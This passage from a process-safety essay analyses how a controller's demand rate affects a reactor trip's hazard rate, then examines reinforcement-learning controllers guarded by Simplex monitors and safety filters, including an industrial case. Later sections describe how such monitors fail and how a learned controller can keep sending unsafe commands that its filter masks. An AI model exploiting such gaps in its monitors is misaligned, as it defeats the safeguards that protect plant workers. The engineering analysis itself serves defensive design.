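1. The trip works at the start of the interval. Faults are rare, so the chance that one appears in a short time dt is about λ dt.
2. If a fault appears at time t, the reactor runs without protection for the remaining T − t. When demands arrive at random, the chance of at least one in that period is 1 − e^(−D(T − t)).
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over every t from 0 to T gives the expected number of accidents per test interval, λ[T − (1 − e^(−DT))/D].
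4. Dividing by T gives the hazard rate:

H = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

When demands are rare, DT is small and (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT) is close to 1 − DT/2. The hazard rate is then about λDT/2, so doubling the demand rate roughly doubles the accident rate. When demands are frequent, the same fraction shrinks towards zero and H approaches λ, because a demand follows so soon after the trip fails that nearly every trip failure causes an accident.

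Suppose the reactor's trip has a λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour (0.00876 per year) and the plant tests it once a year. The last column of the table shows the result of a common shortcut, multiplying D by the average probability of failure on demand.

| Demands per year | Hazard rate per year | One accident in | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,360 years | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 310 years | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
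| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 200 years | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 12 | 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 125 years | 5.3 × 10⁻² |

Going from one demand in ten years to one a month multiplies the demand rate by 120 but the hazard rate by only about 19. Even so, if the team wants no more than one runaway in 2,000 years, the trip meets that target at 0.1 demands per year but misses it by a factor of 16 at 12 demands per year.

The shortcut works well when demands are rare but overestimates the accident rate when they are frequent. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe the average probability of failure on demand as the mean fraction of a test interval that the function spends out of action, and note that it does not depend on the demand rate as such. For the reactor, this probability is λT/2, or 0.0044, which is equivalent to about 1.6 days a year. If the trip fails halfway through a year with 12 demands,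 six demands remain before the next test. The shortcut counts all six as accidents, although the first would have wrecked the reactor or at least led someone to repair the trip. It therefore gives one accident in 19 years, more than six times the true rate.

*Hardware Reliability Metrics*, an engineering blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that accidents can never outnumber the trip's own failures. The post adds that the standard IEC 63161 calls the curve connecting the two limits the Henley/Kumamoto equation.

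The shortcut is cautious, but it can lead a company to buy a better trip than it needs or test more often than necessary. The opposite shortcut, which takes λ as the hazard rate whatever the demand rate, is also cautious for a single trip but may not be for two trips in parallel. Tveit (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated redundant systems and found that the usual formula for failures per hour understated the risk at intermediate demand rates, while the formula for failure on demand increasingly overstated it.

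Frequent demands also make testing less effective. At 0.1 demands per year, testing the trip every month instead of every year cuts the hazard rate by a factor of almost 12. At 12 demands per year, the same change cuts it by a factor of only 2.5, because a demand often reveals the fault before the next test.

The formula is pessimistic if the plant has another way to detect a failed trip. If the control system continuously compares the trip's sensor with its own, it may detect a drifting sensor within minutes, and λ should then include only the faults that the comparison misses.

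The hazard rate also depends on whether demands arrive at random, as assumed. A badly tuned controller might cause 12 demands in one afternoon and none for the rest of the year. If the trip has failed, the first of the 12 causes the accident and stops production, so the hazard rate is closer to the figure for one demand a year.

### Where the demand rate comes from

D includes every demand on the trip, whatever its cause. *IS/IEC 61511-2 (2003)* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2008), the Indian edition of IEC's superseded 2003 guidance on applying IEC 61511, tells analysts to look for demands during start-up, shutdown and continuous operation. It also lists maintenance errors, controllers left on manual, and the loss of services such as cooling water, compressed air and power.

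A better controller therefore may not lower the hazard rate much. If coolant pumps cause most of the demands on the reactor's trip, an FMEA of the controller addresses only a small part of D. A backup processor may also help less than it appears to, because the sensors and valves in process controls usually have no backup.

When demands are rare, an error in D changes the hazard rate by almost the same factor. Suppose the team assumes 0.1 controller failures per year, roughly the lowest rate IEC 61511 allows, but the controller actually causes a demand every two years. The hazard rate rises from one accident in 2,360 years to one in about 540. The trip meets the target of one in 2,000 years only if demands occur at most about once in eight years, so the assumed rate of one in ten years leaves very little margin.

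exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from a functional safety company, argues that process companies have no means of validating the demand rate before operation, so their designs may underpredict accidents. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the difficulty is real. Even after start-up, a plant that expects one demand in ten years would need decades of records to confirm the figure. It would discover a much higher rate far sooner. Two demands in the first year should be enough to make the team reconsider both the trip's design and any decision to defer the controller's FMEA.

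That review should start with how the controller behaves when something around it fails. HSE advises designers to consider loss of main power, loss of power to the input and output cards, broken or short-circuited signal wires, failed processors and failed communications. For the reactor, engineers could set the coolant valve to open when it loses its signal, which would remove a group of demands without a part-by-part study of the controller.

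### High-demand mode

The standards treat a trip differently once it has to act more than once a year. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes the three modes in IEC 61511. A function in *low-demand mode* has to act no more than once a year, and one in *high-demand mode* has to act more often. A function in *continuous mode* keeps the process safe as part of normal operation.

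Lundteigen and colleagues report that, for high-demand functions, IEC 61511 lets engineers use either the probability of failure on demand, as in low-demand mode, or dangerous failures per hour, as in continuous mode. The standard gives no guidance on choosing between them.

The choice makes a large difference to the reactor. At 0.1 demands per year, the trip has a probability of failure on demand of 0.0044, which puts it in SIL 2. At 12 demands per year, engineers who use failures per hour would put the same trip in SIL 1, because its rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour is at the lower edge of that band. The requirement also rises to SIL 3 if the trip is the only protection, because one runaway in 2,000 years is 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

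Redundancy requirements also change. A SIL 2 function in low-demand mode may consist of one sensor, one logic unit and one valve. In high-demand or continuous mode, it must still work after one dangerous hardware fault, which usually means at least duplicating parts. Lundteigen and colleagues note that this rule applies whichever reliability measure the engineers choose. A plant may therefore have to add hardware to an unchanged trip because a controller causes two demands a year. A learned controller could have the same effect if the safety layer often has to override its commands.

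If the trip is the last line of defence and engineers use failures per hour, the tolerable accident rate alone determines how often the trip may fail. The controller's failure rate does not affect that limit. Reducing demands from 12 to six a year would not relax the requirements, and the formula gives a real improvement of only 9%. Relaxing them would require one demand a year or fewer in total. An early FMEA of a troublesome controller might be worth the effort if it could achieve that.

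The boundary of one demand a year is hard to justify from the formula because the result depends on D multiplied by T, not on D alone. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction "somewhat arbitrary" and derives an approximation for the average probability of failure on demand that varies with the demand rate. An older definition, which Tveit uses, also compared the demand rate with the frequency of testing, but IEC has since dropped that criterion.

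Analog Devices gives the example of a single-channel safety function that fails dangerously about once in ten million hours and is never tested during its 20-year life. At slightly more than one demand a year, its failure rate per hour qualifies for SIL 3. At slightly less than one, the usual low-demand calculation puts it in SIL 2, even though its failures should lead to fewer accidents when it has to act less often.

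The error here is in the low-demand calculation. At one demand a year, it predicts ten accidents for every failure of the function, while the full formula gives 0.95. Analog Devices cites a warning in IEC 61508 that the approximation is valid only when the average time between demands is at least ten times the test interval. For a 20-year test interval, the limit is one demand in 200 years. The reactor, with yearly tests and one demand in ten years, just meets the condition. HSE gives much the same ratio as a rule of thumb for how often to test.

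Lundteigen and colleagues give an example in which more frequent demands require more frequent tests. A drum collects gas from equipment that has to release pressure, and a safety function opens the drum's outlet valve when the pressure gets too high. If that fails, a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure. The tolerable accident rate is one in 10,000 years, and the figures imply that the mechanical device fails once in 100 demands. The safety function needs about four tests a year if there are two demands a year, and 36 if there are 20.

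They consider very frequent testing unrealistic, partly because the tests wear out the equipment, and recommend giving credit for successful responses to real demands. That seems sensible but would not solve the whole problem. With the full hazard-rate formula in place of the shortcut, 20 demands a year would still require about 29 tests. Most of this testing is needed because the hardware fails too often for the job, so the plant would need a more reliable function or far fewer demands.

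### When the controller and the trip share a part

The formula assumes that demands and trip failures are unrelated. A shared part breaks that assumption, because the fault that makes the controller misbehave also prevents the trip from responding. Suppose the reactor's controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, and 5% of those failures come from a temperature sensor that the trip also uses. Those shared-sensor failures alone cause 0.005 accidents per year, or one every 200 years. This is about twelve times the hazard rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year for a trip with its own sensor.

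According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the total hazard rate is the dangerous failure rate of the shared parts plus the hazard rate from all other demands. For the reactor, the total is about 0.0054 per year, and the shared sensor accounts for more than 90% of it.

Improving the rest of the trip barely helps. Even with a perfect logic unit and valve, the plant would still have one accident in 200 years. Yearly tests also do little, because a failed sensor disables the trip and creates the demand at the same moment. A test could catch a slow drift before it became dangerous, but not a sudden failure.

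For the shared path to fall to the level of everything else, the sensor could cause no more than about one in 240 controller failures. A team therefore needs to know whether the shared fraction is 5% or 0.4%. It can't learn this by assuming the worst controller output, so it has to trace causes, at least for the parts that both systems depend on.

The guidance in the Indian edition calls for an FMEA at this point to establish whether a single event can disable more than one protection layer, or the ordinary control system together with a protection layer. How detailed it needs to be depends on the risk. A team can keep this analysis small by listing what the two systems share and examining only those items, and leave the rest of the controller's FMEA for later.

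The table applies advice from HSE and the Indian text to parts and services that a reactor's controller and trip might share.

| Shared item | How one fault can defeat both | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | It reads too low, so the controller cuts the coolant and the trip sees no danger | A separate sensor for the trip |
| Feed valve | It jams open, and neither system can close it | A separate shut-off valve |
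| Power supply | Its loss upsets the controller and disables a trip that needs power to act | A trip that closes the valve when power fails |
| Network | A fault corrupts or blocks messages from both systems | Direct wiring between the trip and its valve |
| Software | Both computers contain the same error or follow the same mistaken specification | Different technology for the trip, and a separate check of its specification |
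| Maintenance staff | One technician calibrates both sensors wrongly | Separate procedures and an independent check |

Separate hardware can still share faults if both systems use the same model. Two identical sensors protect against one wearing out, but a design error could affect both. Different technologies help with that. However, the Indian text notes that technicians make fewer mistakes with devices they know. An unfamiliar sensor is a poor way to achieve independence if nobody at the plant can calibrate it properly. The text says identical equipment may be acceptable up to SIL 3 if the team examines the common causes of failure and makes them less likely.

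The controller and the trip may sometimes share a sensor or valve, but only if diagnostics catch enough of the shared device's dangerous failures and the trip still has time to make the process safe. According to the text, this is difficult even at SIL 1, and SIL 2 and above normally need separate devices. If they share a valve, the trip should at least be able to override the controller by cutting the power or air at the valve, although this won't help if the valve is jammed.

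Some connections between the controller and the trip improve safety. Engineers can send a copy of the trip's temperature signal to the controller through an isolator, which keeps faults in the controller from reaching the trip. The controller can then compare that reading with its own and raise an alarm when they differ. If the trip has three sensors, the controller can use their middle reading, so that one bad sensor no longer causes a demand. The team still has to check what happens to the trip when a sensor fails, since only two good sensors remain.

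Another independent layer can also make a shared part tolerable. *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a chapter from a guide to LOPA, uses a failure probability of one in 100 for a relief valve with an adequate design basis and proper inspection and maintenance. Such a valve on the reactor would reduce accidents from the shared sensor to one in 20,000 years. But the chapter lists published values from one in ten to one in 100,000. A valve too small for a runaway would get no credit.

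### Needless trips and bypasses

A controller can also weaken the trip by changing how operators treat it. Each time the trip closes the feed valve, the plant loses production and someone has to restart the reactor. If this happens often and nothing ever seems to be wrong, operators may start to bypass the trip.

Course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) define a *spurious trip* as one that occurs without a specified process demand. A faulty sensor in the trip system can cause one. A badly tuned controller can cause trips that look just as needless to the operators, but these aren't spurious because the temperature did pass the limit. An engineer who counts only spurious trips would miss them, and would probably try to fix the trip system instead of the controller.

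Even short bypasses raise the accident rate. If operators bypass the reactor's trip for 1% of the time, less than four days a year, the trip won't respond to any demand in that time. At 0.1 demands per year, this adds 0.001 accidents per year, more than twice the rate from the trip's own failures. At 12 demands per year, it adds 0.12 accidents per year, or about one in eight years. The actual rate could be higher, because people tend to bypass a trip when the process is already having problems.

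The US Chemical Safety Board investigated a fatal example at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, where a vessel exploded in August 2008 and killed two workers. The vessel was used to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. An interlock kept methomyl out until the solvent was hot enough. The heater was too weak to reach that temperature properly, so the interlock hindered start-ups, and operators had become used to bypassing it. They bypassed it again while restarting the unit with a new control system. Methomyl built up in the vessel and decomposed in a runaway reaction.

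The interlock had acted correctly, because the solvent was too cold, but its action probably looked needless to operators who had bypassed it before without harm. The underlying fault was in the heating equipment, which no one had given a safety function. An analyst who listed "heater does not reach the required temperature" as a failure mode, and asked what operators would do about it, might have predicted the bypass.

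HSE expects plants to control who may override a trip, and to record, monitor and review each override. Designers can reduce the temptation to override by specifying a limit on nuisance trips, as the Indian text suggests. They can also use three sensors and shut the feed only when two of them agree. These measures won't help for long if the controller keeps driving the temperature to the limit, so plants should count genuine demands as well as spurious ones.

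### Hazards for which no trip exists

Designers build a trip for a hazard they have identified. If the controller can cause a different hazard, the safety layer may not respond, and every controller failure that causes it then leads to an accident. The formula for H does not apply in that case, because no trip covers the hazard. If 1% of the reactor controller's 0.1 failures per year had this effect, they would cause one accident in 1,000 years, which is more than result from all the failures the trip is designed to stop.

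For instance, the reactor's controller could open both the feed and coolant valves fully. The tank might then stay too cold for the feed to react, so the temperature would never reach the trip's limit. The tank would fill until it overflowed, and a temperature trip could not prevent this, however reliable it was.

HSE warns about a similar problem in batch plants, where the control system often measures out the ingredients. If a wrong quantity could start an unintended reaction, the company needs another safeguard of sufficient integrity. Otherwise the controller is performing a safety function, even if the plant's documents don't say so.

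The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described an accident at a computer-controlled batch reactor. The programmers had set the computer to sound an alarm and leave all its outputs unchanged if it detected a fault in the plant. It received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer held the flow at that low rate while the reaction sped up. The reactor overheated, its relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

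The relief valve kept the vessel from bursting, but only by releasing the contents. Nothing stopped the overheating first. The computer had followed its program, so an FMEA of its circuit cards would have found nothing wrong. According to Kletz, the plant had carried out a HAZOP, but the team treated the computer as a black box and did not ask how it would respond to a fault at each stage of the batch. A functional FMEA with a row for "coolant flow stays fixed while the reaction speeds up" would have led the team to ask this before anyone chose the computer.

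## Learned controllers behind a safety layer

The HAZOP team in Kletz's accident could have asked about the computer's program, but a learned controller has no such program. Suppose the reactor's owners replace its temperature controller with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In training, the network runs a simulated reactor many thousands of times. It gains points for fast batches and loses them for overheating, and the training software adjusts the network's internal numbers to favour whatever scored well. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the coolant valve will do at 165 °C with the stirrer running slowly.

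A learned controller fails in different ways from an ordinary one, and some of them weaken the premises of the argument for deferral. This is true even though the high-temperature trip is unchanged and a component FMEA would reveal little about a neural network.

### How a learned controller goes wrong

An FMEA of a learned controller's computer would find dead power supplies and loose connectors, but the controller can also send a dangerous command in response to an unusual set of readings when no part of it has failed. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that engineers usually regard trained software as a black box, and that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

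One of his examples is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an experimental Uber vehicle hit a woman walking her bicycle across a road. The sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of the obstacle during the last five seconds. Volvo, the carmaker, had fitted a separate automatic braking system, which was the closest thing the vehicle had to an independent safety layer. Uber's own system had replaced it and did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

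Errors of this kind tend to cluster in conditions that were rare or missing in training, such as a heat wave, a new recipe or a restart after maintenance. The network still produces a command, and nothing about the command shows that it is unreliable. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), published by a liaison council of three Japanese ministries, describes a controller from the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks that has to indicate when the plant is outside the controller's training range. The developers also have to limit how often it wrongly reports that the plant is inside that range. This detection can also fail, and it may be least reliable in the most unfamiliar conditions.

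A learned controller's failure rate is also hard to estimate. Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that many machine-learning models are statistical, so part of the allowance for dangerous random failures has to cover their wrong outputs. Their paper is about safety-related uses, but the same reasoning applies to the demand rate of a non-safety controller. The team has to add the network's wrong commands to the hardware failures, and it needs evidence for both.

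A database of generic equipment is little help in estimating the failure rate of a network trained for one reactor. Ladkin describes statistical evaluation of safety-related software as controversial. That leaves operating experience, which builds up slowly. If a controller has run for n years without a dangerous failure, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n per year, at 95% confidence. The table applies this limit to the reactor's trip. It assumes that the trip has one unnoticed fault per million hours and is tested yearly, and that every controller failure causes a demand on it.

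| Operation without a dangerous failure | Failures per year that the record cannot rule out | Corresponding accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 | One in 118 years |
| 1 year | 3 | One in 167 years |
| 4 years | 0.75 | One in 385 years |
| 34 years | 0.09 | One in 2,680 years |

Only the last row supports a rate near the 10⁻⁵ per hour that the standards set as a floor, and only that row meets the target of one runaway in 2,000 years. The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary controller, but its owners can often use records from hundreds of similar loops.

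The table also assumes that the controller never changes. Retraining a network can alter its behaviour in every condition, including those where it worked well. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary software can often show which other functions the change doesn't affect, but engineers have no comparable way to limit the effects of retraining. Ladkin cites research that found networks whose decisions depended on the order of their training data. The count therefore restarts with each new version, unless the team can show that the new version behaves like the old one.

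Plant owners can't avoid the problem by never retraining the controller. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the same Japanese council, calls for updating the model when equipment or operating procedures change, because such changes affect the model's output. The owners of an ageing plant may therefore have to choose between a controller that no longer fits the plant and a retrained one with no operating record.

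### The bounding premises with a learned controller

The Japanese guidelines accept a version of the bounding argument, in which a learned component may not need to meet requirements for avoiding risk if independent safety systems protect the plant. Whether that is right for a particular plant depends on the four premises.

The premise that the trip can handle any output holds up best, because a neural network cannot open a valve further than a faulty circuit card can. A plate with a small hole, fitted in the feed line, limits the flow equally in either case. However, the team should take sequences of commands more seriously than before. Training searches for sequences that score well, and these may include a rapid oscillation that no engineer would have programmed.

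The network may also change the plant's operating conditions, so that a bad command arrives when the plant is in a different state. Hotter batches finish sooner, so it might learn to run the reactor at 170 °C instead of 150 °C. Because a hotter mixture reacts faster, the worst heating rate might rise, for example from 15 °C to 20 °C per minute. The time between the trip point and damage would then fall from 80 to 60 seconds, and engineers would need to recalculate whether the trip acts in time.

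Running hotter also raises the demand rate. Suppose ordinary upsets raise the temperature by 30 °C once in ten years and by 10 °C once a month. At 150 °C only the larger upsets reach the trip point, but at 170 °C all of them do. Demands rise from 0.1 to 12 a year, and accidents from one in 2,360 years to one in 125, even though the network is doing what its training rewarded. The Japanese guidelines warn that optimisation may reduce stability when it pushes operating conditions to the limit, and they recommend measures such as restricting the output range. The team could also penalise the network during training for approaching the trip point, or fix the target temperature and let the network control only how the reactor reaches it.

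Independence can fail in a way a wiring diagram would not show. If engineers use one simulator both to train the network and to choose the trip's limit, an error in the simulator affects both. If the simulator underestimates the heat of reaction, for example, the network would learn to keep too much feed in the tank and the engineers would set the trip too high.

A copy of the trip's temperature signal is usually a useful check for an ordinary controller, but it could be a hazard as an input to the network. If the network had learned to keep that signal just below the trip point, it would run the tank hotter whenever the trip's sensor drifted low, so the same fault would cause the overheating and delay the trip.

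### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can reduce the number of demands by putting a simpler controller between the learned one and the trip. The Simplex architecture does this. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it began as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. It works as follows:

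1. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command. Nobody has to prove anything about it.
2. A runtime monitor reads the state of the plant and, in some designs, the proposed command.
3. The monitor works out whether the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe if the high-performance controller remained in charge until the next check.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the monitor transfers control to the fallback.
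5. The fallback, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, brings the plant back to a safe condition. The monitor may then return control to the high-performance controller.

The fallback does not have to do the same job as the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. In the reactor, the fallback can shut the feed and open the coolant valve fully. That may ruin the batch, but this fallback is much easier to verify than a network that tries to finish the batch quickly.

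The switching rule depends on the set of states from which the fallback can recover. As an illustration, suppose tests show that, with the fallback in charge, each 100 kg of unreacted feed in the tank can raise the temperature by at most 5 °C. From 160 °C with 300 kg in the tank, the temperature would peak at 175 °C. With 500 kg it would peak at 185 °C, above the trip point. If T is the temperature in °C and m is the unreacted feed in kilograms, the fallback can keep the reactor at or below 180 °C whenever

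T + 0.05m ≤ 180

The monitor must switch before the reactor reaches that boundary. If it checks every ten seconds, it has to allow for the worst commands the network could send before the next check. At 15 °C per minute, the temperature could rise by 2.5 °C. A fully open feed valve could add 10 kg, equivalent to another 0.5 °C. The monitor therefore switches when T + 0.05m exceeds 177. At 160 °C, that happens when the tank holds more than 340 kg of unreacted feed.

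Real plants rarely have a boundary this simple. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes using real-time reachability to decide when to switch. In the computing time available between checks, the monitor calculates which states the plant could reach, and it switches if any of them is unsafe.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the uncertified, high-performance controller can act freely only within the fallback's certified region. If engineers can certify only a small part of the states from which the fallback could recover, the boundary will be too cautious and the monitor will often switch to the fallback unnecessarily. The paper's design therefore has several fallback controllers and works out the safe region during operation,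 according to the circumstances, so that the uncertified controller can stay in charge over a wider range.

In the reactor, the monitor acts before the temperature reaches the trip point, so a good monitor reduces demands on the trip but does not replace it. The monitor may share a temperature sensor, computer and power supply with the network. If the team relies on the monitor to lower the calculated accident rate, it is serving a safety function.

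### Safety filters

A *safety filter* lets a learned controller run the system but changes its commands when necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter using the largest set of states from which suitable commands can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter changes a command if and only if that command would take the system out of this set.

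Practical filters need some measure of how close a command comes to danger. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) calls this the safety margin. If s is the current state and a is the command, a typical filter passes the command when

Δ(s, a) > Δ_min

where Δ is the margin and Δ_min is the smallest acceptable value. When the command fails the test, many filters look for the nearest command that passes. For a proposed command û, they choose the command u that makes ‖u − û‖² as small as possible while still meeting the safety condition.

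Suppose the reactor is at 165 °C and holds 280 kg of unreacted feed, so T + 0.05m is 179. The network commands another 10 kg of feed over the next ten seconds, during which the temperature will rise by 0.8 °C. This would raise T + 0.05m to 180.3. The filter cuts the feed to 4 kg, which brings the total to exactly 180, and leaves the coolant command unchanged. Because the filter checks the actual command, it can let the reactor run closer to the boundary than the Simplex monitor above, which is designed for the worst possible command.

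The filter may find no safe command close to the proposed one. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots that compete in a touchdown game, the filter makes a fixed number of attempts to find one and uses a fallback controller if they all fail. The two designs therefore overlap in practice. But that filter's safety estimate and fallback are both learned, and they are much harder to verify than a rule that shuts one valve and opens another.

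*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter itself. The training reward penalizes violations of safety limits, penalizes changes to the command in proportion to the square of the change, and adds a bonus for leaving the command almost unchanged. The designers choose the weight of each term, and if they penalize command changes heavily, the filter could learn to tolerate small violations. The reward alone therefore does not guarantee safety, and someone still has to verify the trained filter before a plant relies on it.

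### Where monitors and filters break

The calculations above depend on the figure of 5 °C per 100 kg. If a new recipe doubled it and nobody updated the monitor, the monitor would still allow 340 kg of unreacted feed at 160 °C. The fallback would take over too late, and the temperature would peak at 194 °C instead of 177 °C. The trip would act at 180 °C, but it would only close a feed line that the fallback had already shut. The peak would still be six degrees below the reactor's limit, but neither layer would have acted in time to lower it. A team that adds a monitor should therefore check whether the monitor and the trip protect the plant by the same action.

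Bad measurements have a similar effect. If the shared temperature sensor reads 10 °C too low, the network, the monitor and the fallback all act on the same false value. The amount of unreacted feed is even less certain, because the monitor estimates it from flow measurements and a model of the reaction. A separate sensor for the trip protects against an error in the shared sensor, but not against an error in the estimate of unreacted feed.

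Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters can also cause *chattering*, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth. A Simplex monitor can do the same if it returns control to the network as soon as the reactor crosses back over the boundary, because the network may immediately push the reactor out again. This repeated switching wears out valves. In a reactor, it could also cause the coolant oscillation that lets unreacted feed build up, so the safety equipment would create the failure mode. Engineers can reduce the risk by returning control only when T + 0.05m has fallen well below the switching point, for instance to 170.

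A monitor does not protect against hazards that its designers left out. The boundary in this example does not limit the liquid level, so it does not prevent a cold tank from overflowing. At 60 °C, the monitor would allow more than two tonnes of unreacted feed, which might be more than the tank can hold. Training may make such oversights more dangerous, because a network penalized only for high temperatures is not trained to avoid a full tank.

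### Experiments with learned controllers

The 2025 and 2026 experiments mostly use simulations or small robots, so they are better evidence about how the designs behave than about how often a plant would need its safety trip.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a learned planner that chose how sharply a drifting car should turn and a filter that adjusted the choice to keep future driving within physical limits. Early in training, the filter changed the commands heavily, yet the car still strayed so far from its path that the episode ended early. Later, the filter made fewer corrections and the episodes lasted longer. Training also converged faster with the filter than without it.

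The researchers illustrated this with three episodes from different stages of training. These are enough to show a trend, but an engineer who needs a demand rate would want a count over many hours of operation. The early episodes also show that a filter that intervenes often may be failing.

*FAITH* (2026) reports safety rates for controllers trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In one comparison, a baseline without a filter had a safety rate of 21.53%. In another part of the study, the researchers kept a trained filter unchanged while training new controllers through it. These controllers had safety rates of 99.98% in one environment and 100% in another. Because the figures come from separate comparisons, the gap between them does not measure the filter's effect on a single task.

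Even 99.98% may be too low for a plant. If it meant one violation in 5,000 batches, a reactor that ran 500 batches a year would have a violation about every ten years. That might be tolerable, but only with a good trip as backup. The reported uncertainty, 0.04 percentage points, is also larger than the 0.02-point shortfall from 100%. A safety rate does not measure how many commands the filter had to correct, so a controller that needs a correction every minute could have the same score as one that needs a correction once a year.

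Whether a controller comes to rely on its filter depends partly on how training assigns rewards. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the reward depends on the command after filtering, so an unsafe command earns the same reward as a safe one if the filter turns both into the same action. That reward does not discourage the unsafe command, and the controller could keep sending it for as long as the filter is there.

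*FAITH* tested the opposite approach and found that a controller not trained through the filter performed worse at its task because it had not adapted to the filter's corrections. Safety also fell slightly. The paper suggests that the controller proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the filter's training data and made a good filter harder to learn.

*Turning Safety into Competence* reports more encouraging behaviour. Its controllers train and operate with the same filter, and they learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. This usefully reduces interruptions, but it also makes the controllers dependent on that filter. The researchers describe using the same filter in both stages as critical to their approach.

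These results suggest that training with a filter usually makes a controller work better while the filter is present. They are much weaker evidence about what happens if the filter fails. A team could test that by running the finished controller in simulation with the filter switched off, delayed or supplied with a false temperature, and counting how often the reactor reaches the trip point. If the count is high, the filter is part of normal control, and the team should use the count from the runs without the filter to estimate how much a filter failure would change the trip's demand rate.

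There is less evidence about changed conditions. Jäger and colleagues injected faults into a path-tracking system for mobile robots and report that their Simplex design kept it safe. The design also protected the system from a controller trained by behavioural cloning, which imitates recorded examples. This is evidence that the design handles the faults they injected, but not that it would handle a wrong recipe in a chemical plant.

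### Learned controllers in service

NASA tested a learned controller on a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s. Ladkin describes how an adaptive neural network worked with a conventional control system. One aim was to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. The network had considerable authority because it could influence the commands to the actuators. A human pilot was on board, and the flights took place over a sparsely populated part of the Mojave Desert, which protected people on the ground more than it protected the pilot.

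According to a 2010 account by Nguyen and Jacklin, which Ladkin quotes, engineers at that time checked adaptive flight controllers by simulating them over an "exhaustive state space" with random sampling. Random sampling can cover many states but not all of them. Ladkin concludes that in 2024 the standards still did not deal adequately with the safety of adaptive controllers.

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant, formerly owned by JSR, now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators there had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. The control company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement learning controller to make these adjustments. The main accounts come from Yokogawa and the plant's owner, including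 Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which was produced with Yokogawa's support.

The companies gave the controller authority in stages. They trained it on a simulator, and engineers then checked its behaviour against plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. It took direct control of the valves on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year, it handled an outdoor temperature range of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feedstock, and used about 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

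The protection resembled the reactor's. The controller worked within rule-based limits, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Sakura told the conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The team also limited the task to two valves on one column, which makes the outputs much easier to bound than those of a whole plant.

Operators could also stop the controller and return to conventional control, but this is a weaker safeguard than an interlock. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35-day test, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The movements turned out to be harmless, and the staff later described the controller's reliability as "100%". After many harmless surprises like these, operators may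 be slower to react to a dangerous one.

The four-year record is impressive for a new technology, but on the arithmetic above it could not rule out a rate of 0.75 dangerous failures a year, even if the model had stayed the same throughout. It is unclear whether it did. Yokogawa says that a new version went into operation in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, but a Yokogawa executive says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the same model remained in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. These statements may refer to different shutdowns. The plant's staff also said they were building another version, with the old one available if it did not work. This is a sensible precaution because the old version has at least some operating record.

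The published assessment covers an earlier arrangement. In the Japanese council's March 2021 summary, the system only advises the operator, who decides whether to use the recommended settings. To avoid risk, the outputs must stay within the equipment's permitted operating range and the predictions must remain accurate under various conditions, according to the assessment. The developers trained the controller on simulated data and planned to test it on a year of data from the real equipment.

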